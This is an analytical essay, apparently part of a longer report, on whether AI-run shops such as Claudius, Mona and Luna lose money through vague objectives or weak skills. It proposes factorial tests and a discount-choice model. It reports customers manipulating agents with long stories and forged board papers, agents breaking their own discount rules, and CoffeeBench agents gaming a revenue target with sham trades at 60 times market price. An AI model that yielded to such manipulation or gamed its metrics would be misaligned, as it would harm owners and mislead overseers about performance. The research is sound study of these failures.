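**A weighted scorecard** is, in principle, closest to what the owner needs, because it specifies how much of one result she would give up for another. The evidence for it comes from outside the shops. In *EconEvals*, models given two goals and no ranking fell back on defaults that the owner hadn't chosen. The live businesses' published instructions contain no weights, and Seymour Cash's targets for revenue, sales volume and losses didn't specify how much of one to trade for another. A scorecard also has to include everything that matters, or it will recreate the problem with refunds.

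A fixed limit should be harder to argue with than a goal. Employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price, which a 50% margin rule forbids however charming the customer is. About 25 editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference, and it refused requests for firearms, edible insects and marijuana (Fortune, 2026). But Andon Labs' live agents have given discounts that their instructions forbade. Axel Backlund, the other founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages, but gave in whenever someone built up a story over ten or more.

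Agents keep to limits more reliably when software or a person enforces them. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay for stock by itself, so every purchase had to go through a human. But an enforced limit doesn't stop an agent from going right up to it. Petersson described an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with about $1,600 in its account. The software rejected the order, so the agent bought three, which left it with roughly $100. Petersson considered this the worst possible decision.

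Procedures have the best evidence from the live shops, since Anthropic singled out the price and delivery check. A procedure might also have helped Mona, the Stockholm café's agent. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Checking the equipment before each new order would have caught this mistake, but a more precise profit target would not have.

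Petersson suggested going further and having the agent make a routine of whatever works. If an item reliably sells ten units a week, the agent would reorder it automatically and use only a few of the machine's slots to try out new products. Andon Labs had not tested this, and its founders were more interested in what models could do without such help.

Seymour Cash's message also required Claudius to get the manager's approval for all financial decisions. This did little good, because the manager shared Claudius's blind spots and approved most requests for leniency as well as the onion contract. During a vote on the manager's name, one customer, an employee, persuaded Claudius to announce that a colleague named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to restore Seymour to the job.

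Asking a person works better, at least for bad ideas that are easy to spot. Backlund said if he could have a human check only one thing, it would be outgoing emails. Andon Labs stopped a message in which one agent tried to order "state of the art NLP algorithms" for its vending machine from someone at MIT, with a budget of $1 million.

### Why the recovery doesn't isolate the objective

Anthropic's two phases can't provide the V_loose and V_full needed to estimate the objective gap, because too much else changed between them. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and reminders, and Clothius took over the merchandise. Anthropic changed the setup throughout and says there was no clean boundary between the phases.

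Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would reduce discounts even if the agent hadn't improved. How much this matters depends on how unusual those customers were. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that if nobody knew an AI ran the machine, the simulation would predict its results better than a trial among AI researchers would. Backlund was less sure, because he expects people to play tricks on any agent they can chat with.

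Of the five additions, the sales targets and the margin rule are mainly statements of what the owner wants. The visible costs and the price check are mainly know-how, and the firmer prompts are an unknown mixture of the two. Anthropic gives most of the credit to the know-how and the tools, and little to the manager that set the targets. That counts against the idea that the first phase lost money mainly because terms were missing from the stated objective, although a better-behaved manager with the same targets might have helped more.

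### Changes during the live businesses of 2026

The best-documented changes in Andon Labs' 2026 businesses did not alter the stated goal. The company switched Mona, the AI that runs its Stockholm café, from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two would manage it. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a barista found the early Mona flexible and not pushy, while the later one checked the stock down to the box. The later Mona also asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some, although it hadn't ordered any buns for the café and most of the menu was unavailable.

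If Mona's instructions stayed the same and didn't rank profit against friendliness, the new model put more weight on sales than the old one did. The evidence is one barista's impression, and the agent's circumstances had also changed. In the café's first weeks, UNB reported that the business had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of over $21,000, so a manager at that point had good reason to push harder for sales.

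The company's four radio stations offer a cleaner comparison, because each model started with the same prompt and budget. According to the Croatian article *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*, published by Bug, the stations together earned a few hundred dollars in five months and spent it on new songs. The shared profit goal did little to make the models behave alike. Gemini's station repeated the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in about 99% of its commentary for 84 consecutive days. Only 3% of the 5,404 messages Grok produced in one week became speech that listeners could hear. GPT's station developed no repetitive loops.

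*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent in the San Francisco boutique, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the employee go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

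Luna needed to find a rule it already had, so nobody had to add a term to its objective. But the question about fit was also leading, and an agent that tends to agree with whoever is writing might have recommended dismissal even without the policy.

The dismissal did not address the shop's larger problem, which was a lack of customers. An explicit profit goal and punctual staff do not give passers-by a reason to come in. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, with $60,000 left of the original $100,000. That balance is hard to reconcile with Entrepreneur's earlier figure of a $62,000 loss after four months, unless the two count different costs. On another visit, a clerk had been working for about an hour and had seen two customers, neither of whom bought anything. *When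 an AI agent opens a new store* quotes Backlund as saying that Luna can do each task individually, but that making a profit may take "something more strategic".

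## Separating a misunderstood objective from a lack of skill

Anthropic thought many of Claudius's early mistakes came from missing scaffolding, such as "more careful prompts" and "easier-to-use business tools". An owner deciding what to pay for needs to know how much each would help.

### What each explanation predicts

If an agent has misunderstood what its owner wants, rewriting the objective and changing nothing else should improve its results, mainly in decisions that involve trade-offs. The rival explanations do not predict this pattern.

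| Cause of the losses | Effect of rewriting only the objective |
|---|---|
| Missing tools | Very little, since the agent still can't see what it paid for its stock |
| Lost memory | Early decisions improve, but the gain fades as the history grows |
| Manipulation by customers | The agent refuses more plain requests but still falls for forged documents |
| Failure to carry out a known policy | The agent's plans improve more than its actions |
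| Weak reasoning | Very little, even when the agent has every figure it needs |

Missing tools and weak reasoning would lead to nearly the same result, so one has to add the tools to tell which is responsible. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents good tools and a precise objective. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. In the prompt, the researchers told it to maximize net assets, defined these as cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock, and listed what raises and lowers them. The agent could look up costs, analyze its sales with database queries and keep a notebook.

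A program that restocked the machines by fixed rules finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. An unstated objective can't explain why those four did worse than the program, and missing tools probably can't either. Some of their mistakes served no goal. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times and bought 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to make four deliveries of four units each when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake, then attempted the same four deliveries five days later.

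Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) got a similar result in *CEO-BENCH*, which grades a simulated software company on its cash after 500 days. Every model finished below a rule-based program. A precise target is evidently not enough for good management, but neither experiment included a vaguer target, so they can't show how much difference the precision made.

### Four versions of one shop

A factorial test would separate a misunderstood objective from a lack of skill. The experimenter runs the same model in the same simulated shop under all four combinations of objective and tools. The objective is either loose, such as "generate profits", or precise, with a time horizon, a value for goodwill and limits on discounts. The agent has either basic tools alone or basic tools plus visible purchase costs, a customer database and better notes. The invented figures below give the average profit by the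 owner's own measure. A competent operator would make $1,000.

| | Basic tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Loose objective | 100 | 500 |
| Precise objective | 400 | 900 |

With a loose objective and basic tools, the agent earns 900 less than the competent operator. If the owner rewrites the objective first, profit rises by 300, and better tools then add 500. If she starts with the tools, they add 400, and rewriting the objective adds another 400. Neither order is more correct, so a fair way to divide the credit is to average each change's contribution across the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value. This credits the objective with 350 and the tools with 450, and leaves 100 of the shortfall unexplained.

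The order matters because each change increases the gain from the other. A precise objective is worth 300 to an agent with basic tools and 400 to one with better tools. An agent that knows exactly how much profit it may give up in a discount still has to find out what the item cost before it can apply the rule.

An investigator studying the same shop would therefore see the tools as the main problem before an upgrade and the objective as the main problem after it, even though the model and the original wording hadn't changed. With basic tools, the objective gap is 300 of a 900 shortfall, or a third. With better tools, it is 400 of a 500 shortfall, or four fifths.

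The averages can also leave out what an owner needs to know. In another imagined shop, the precise objective alone brings profit to 700, the tools alone bring it to 800, and both together bring it to 900. The averages are again 350 and 450, but either change alone produces most of the gain, so the owner should choose the cheaper one. This might happen if the agent stopped selling at a loss as soon as it could see its costs, regardless of the prompt's wording about goodwill.

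Each cell would need more than one run. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated export business ten times under the same market conditions. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in final scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, $188,488 from a starting capital of $80,000, but lost money in one of its ten runs.

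Suppose profit in the invented shop has a standard deviation of 200 from run to run. With ten runs in each cell, the standard error on the objective's average effect would be about 63, which is small enough to detect an effect of 350. The standard error on the extra 100 that the two changes earn together would be about 126, which is larger than the effect itself. Reducing it to 50 would take 64 runs in each cell. An experiment could therefore show with relatively few runs that the objective matters, but still leave open whether the order of the changes matters.

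The precise text should not include advice on running a shop, and the loose one should be about as long and mention profit as often, because merely repeating the profit goal raised prices and profits in the pricing experiment with two firms. Keeping advice out of the precise text is hard. For example, AutoVend's prompt includes the statement that only selling above unit cost increases net assets, which is part of the definition of the objective but also useful advice for an agent that forgets to price above cost.

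Better scaffolding doesn't help every model. In *DeliveryBench* (2025), which tests agents as couriers, adding an explicit planning step raised the net profit of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's first shop, earned more with planning but spent so much that its net profit fell. For example, it kept recharging an e-scooter that had enough battery. The experimenter should therefore use the same model in all four cells and should not expect another model to give the same split.

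### Estimating the weight from the discount log

Profit is an indirect measure of whether an agent has understood its objective, because many other things affect it. The agent's discount decisions are a more direct measure. If the log records what each discount would have saved the customer and cost the shop, a researcher can use a choice model, which relates the probability of a decision to its gains and losses, to estimate the weight the agent implicitly places on customer savings. Economists use such models for shoppers, and Shi and colleagues built their simulated customers from one. In their model, a product's chance of being bought is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of everything in the machine.

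For a shop agent that receives a request for a discount, a simple version is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(–κ(λs – c))),

where s is the customer's saving, c is the profit the owner can expect to lose, and λ is the implied weight. The number κ measures how closely the agent's decisions follow that weight. If κ is large, it nearly always agrees when λs exceeds c and nearly always refuses otherwise. If κ is zero, it agrees half the time whatever the figures.

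Suppose, to invent a log, that many customers ask for discounts of $4. The agent agrees to 73% of these requests when the expected loss is $1, and to 27% when it is $3. Odds of 73 to 27 correspond to an exponent of 1, so

κ(4λ – 1) = 1 and κ(4λ – 3) = –1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives κ = 1, so λ = 0.5. The agent treats a dollar of the customer's savings as worth 50 cents of profit, just above the 0.47 threshold in the earlier example of a customer who wanted 25% off.

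Suppose a second agent agrees to 52% of the cheap requests and 48% of the expensive ones. The same calculation again gives λ = 0.5, but κ is only 0.08, so this agent's choices hardly depend on the figures. An owner who doesn't care about customers' savings might correct the first agent by stating a weight of zero. Stating any weight would make little difference to the second until it takes costs into account, so its problem is closer to a lack of skill.

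The model can also account for pressure from a customer by adding θm inside the inner bracket, where m is the number of messages he has sent and θ is the profit, in dollars, that the agent would give up per message. If θ were 10 cents, an invented value, the more than 140 messages that one reporter sent to the newsroom's Claudius would get him a concession worth over $14. An agent with a fixed taste for generosity would have a θ of zero. A positive θ suggests manipulation, and a precise objective would help against it only if the new text lowered θ as well as λ.

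In a real log, a researcher would have to infer from the agent's written reasoning how likely it thought each customer was to pay full price. Customers who have learned that the agent gives in also ask more often and for more, so the requests are not a random sample. In a simulation, the experimenter could avoid both problems by telling the agent this probability and drawing the size of the request at random. She could then estimate λ under the loose and the precise text. If λ fell from 0.5 to 0.05 and profit barely moved, the agent had understood the new objective and something else was limiting profit.

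### Asking the agent for its goal

A researcher can also ask the agent during the run what it is trying to achieve and compare the answer with its actions. It would be better to ask for a weight, such as how much profit the owner would give up to save a customer $10, than to ask "What is your goal?" The agent can answer the second question by copying the line about profit from its system prompt.

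Suppose the owner would give up nothing, and the discount log implies a weight of 0.5, or $5. If the agent also says she would give up $5, it has misread her, and a precise instruction should help. If it says she would give up nothing, it has understood her objective but doesn't follow it. It may be unable to stick to a policy, or the wish to please that Anthropic suspects may outweigh the instruction. Either way, repeating the objective is unlikely to be enough.

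The question would remind the agent of its goal, and Andon Labs found that such reminders helped its live agents resist customers. Asking could therefore improve the behavior it was supposed to measure. The experimenter can avoid this by copying the agent partway through the run, questioning the copy and then discarding it. Many of these systems also keep notes, which she can read without asking the agent anything.

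Agents sometimes know what is required and fail to do it. In one *Business Arena* run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a warning that it was trading without a permit. It recognized in its reasoning that it had to get the missing certificate, but it never used the tools for checking requirements or applying. It ended the run with 34 violations and $80,000 in fines, equal to its starting capital. Fines in the simulation start at $500 and climb to $2,500 by the fifth violation, so stopping after the first would have avoided nearly all of this loss. Continuing to trade without the permit was a bad choice under any plausible weighting of profit, goodwill and risk.

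*Shopping Companion* (2026) separates learning a buyer's objective from acting on it. Its agent has to infer a shopper's preferences from past conversations and then shop for her. The agent succeeded in 52.5% of cases when it did both at once and in 64.5% when the work was split into two stages, although it had no new information about what she wanted. Telling it which kinds of preference it had missed or got wrong, but not the right answers, raised the success rate to 70.0%. Agents that received the relevant past conversations directly did better still. The agent's difficulty thus came partly from how it organized its work, not only from having to learn her preferences. A shop agent that has to infer its owner's wishes while it haggles with a customer may have the same trouble.

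### Tracing losses to single actions

An owner who wants to know which mistakes were expensive needs a breakdown of the final balance, which Anthropic didn't publish for Claudius. Pan and colleagues built *Business Arena* partly to provide such a breakdown. The agent buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in several countries over 30 simulated days. The software traces every gain and loss back through the sale and the price to the action that caused it and the information the agent used.

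In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out the full cost of delivering one product to Brazil and earned a margin of 31.5% on the order. It underestimated the delivery cost for another product, and the margin was –37.0%. The agent thought it was making money on the second sale, so the loss belongs to the skill gap, even though a sale below cost looks like generosity on a balance sheet.

MiniMax M2.5 made a costlier version of this mistake. In one run it recognized that costs differed between countries, then wrote a pricing program that charged the same price everywhere. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than the goods cost to buy and deliver. The agent had understood the cost differences, so a tool that displayed them more clearly would probably not have helped.

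This method still can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The record may list a discount as a $3 loss even though the customer would have left without it. Pan and colleagues therefore also built a way to save a run and restart it from the same point, with the same market, files and conversation. An experimenter could restore the moment before a discount request, change only the paragraph about the objective, and let both versions continue. The restored conversation would still contain reasoning based on the old objective, so the changed agent would not be quite the same as one that had started with the new objective.

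The restarted versions also need time to run. With Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, Pan and colleagues repeatedly tried several continuations and kept the best two. The final business was worth $108,878 when they chose every five days, but $93,111 when they chose every day, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs with the same computing budget. The business that looked best after a day was often not the best after a month. An experimenter who compared two objectives after one day would have the same problem, since a discount costs money at once and any repeat business comes later.

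### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulation and the newsroom

Nobody has published a factorial test of a live shop, so the closest evidence comes from a model that has worked in both a simulation and a live shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second to Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2 when that benchmark was new. In the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, the same model gave everything away after the forged board meeting. It may have done better in the simulation because Andon Labs had told it exactly what counted, but the two settings also differed in other ways.

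| | Vending-Bench 2 | Newsroom shop |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Highest bank balance after a year, the only basis for the score | Generate profits by stocking popular products |
| Customers | Buy according to a formula, and some write to demand refunds | Journalists who set out to break the agent in a group chat |
| Management | The agent works for a fictional company | A second agent on the same model, which the forged papers also fooled |
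| Evidence | Average of five simulated years | One trial that lasted weeks |

Any of these differences could explain the result. The journalists are the most obvious explanation, because no simulated customer could spend days building a false history for the company. The shop also began with $1,000, according to Futurism, so a few bad purchases were enough to ruin it. The model itself may have differed slightly, since the newsroom version had looser guardrails.

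A precise profit goal might not have prevented the collapse, since the forged papers contained an order from the board and the goal wouldn't specify whose orders counted. One could test this by putting the papers into the simulation and running Sonnet 4.5 with both objectives. If it gave everything away under both, the wording of the profit goal was not the problem.

Anthropic let the reporters test the setups from both phases of its shop. The second-phase setup did well in Anthropic's own office but collapsed in the newsroom. The instructions and tools were roughly the same, but the customers were much more hostile in the newsroom, where the agent was a novelty. This favors manipulation as an explanation for the newsroom's losses, though not decisively, because the office shop didn't run on Sonnet 4.5 throughout, and Anthropic's published profits combine all the shop's locations and aren't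 broken down by model.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the objective. The simulation and the newsroom differed in both objective and customers, while the office and the newsroom had different customers but much the same objective. To isolate it, a researcher would have to give one live shop a loose objective in some weeks and a precise one in others, with the same customers throughout.

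### The missing cells

No published study appears to have run the same model in the same shop in all four cells, and most of the evidence comes from one cell.

| | Basic tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Loose objective | Claudius's first phase, a single live run | Later live shops, whose objectives, models and tools changed together |
| Precise objective | No matched study | Vending-Bench 2 and *AutoVend*, with many models |

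All the studies with loose objectives used live shops, and all those with precise objectives used simulations, so a difference between the rows could come from the customers. The table also has no study of an agent with a precise objective but without good tools, so we can't say whether a precise objective helps such an agent.

In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) came closest to changing only the objective in a business simulation. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, which trade with one another. Each agent's standard instruction is to maximize its net income. In some shorter runs, the researchers replaced only the scoring paragraph in the roasters' prompts. They set a revenue target of $20,000, threatened to replace an agent that missed it, and said profit did not matter.

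In all three runs where GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two agents sold each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price to record the revenue. Adding one sentence, either a warning about an audit or a ban on sales without economic substance, stopped these trades in every run. The agents then sold real coffee below cost to increase revenue. One roaster's average result fell from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the warning and $3,896 with the ban.

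The text strongly affected what the agents did. But the new paragraph replaced their goal instead of filling in its missing terms, so the results don't show how much profit an owner gains by explaining her goal better.

Sugiura and colleagues also changed the agents' abilities while keeping the net-income goal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 over 90 days with the highest reasoning effort and $3,705 with the lowest. A different software harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's average from $5,577 to $12,194, although the three runs in each condition varied widely. An agent's reasoning and software can therefore make a large difference even when the objective stays the same. They did not combine these changes with the change of objective, so we can't tell whether a clearer goal helps a stronger agent more, as it did in the invented shop.

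Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A 90-day *CoffeeBench* run costs $124 in model fees on average, so ten runs in each of four cells would cost about $5,000. The 64 runs per cell needed to study the order in the invented example would cost about $32,000. Adding a third factor, whether customers argue or stay silent, would double either figure, but it would be worth including because the test couldn't otherwise show whether a precise objective still helps when customers argue.
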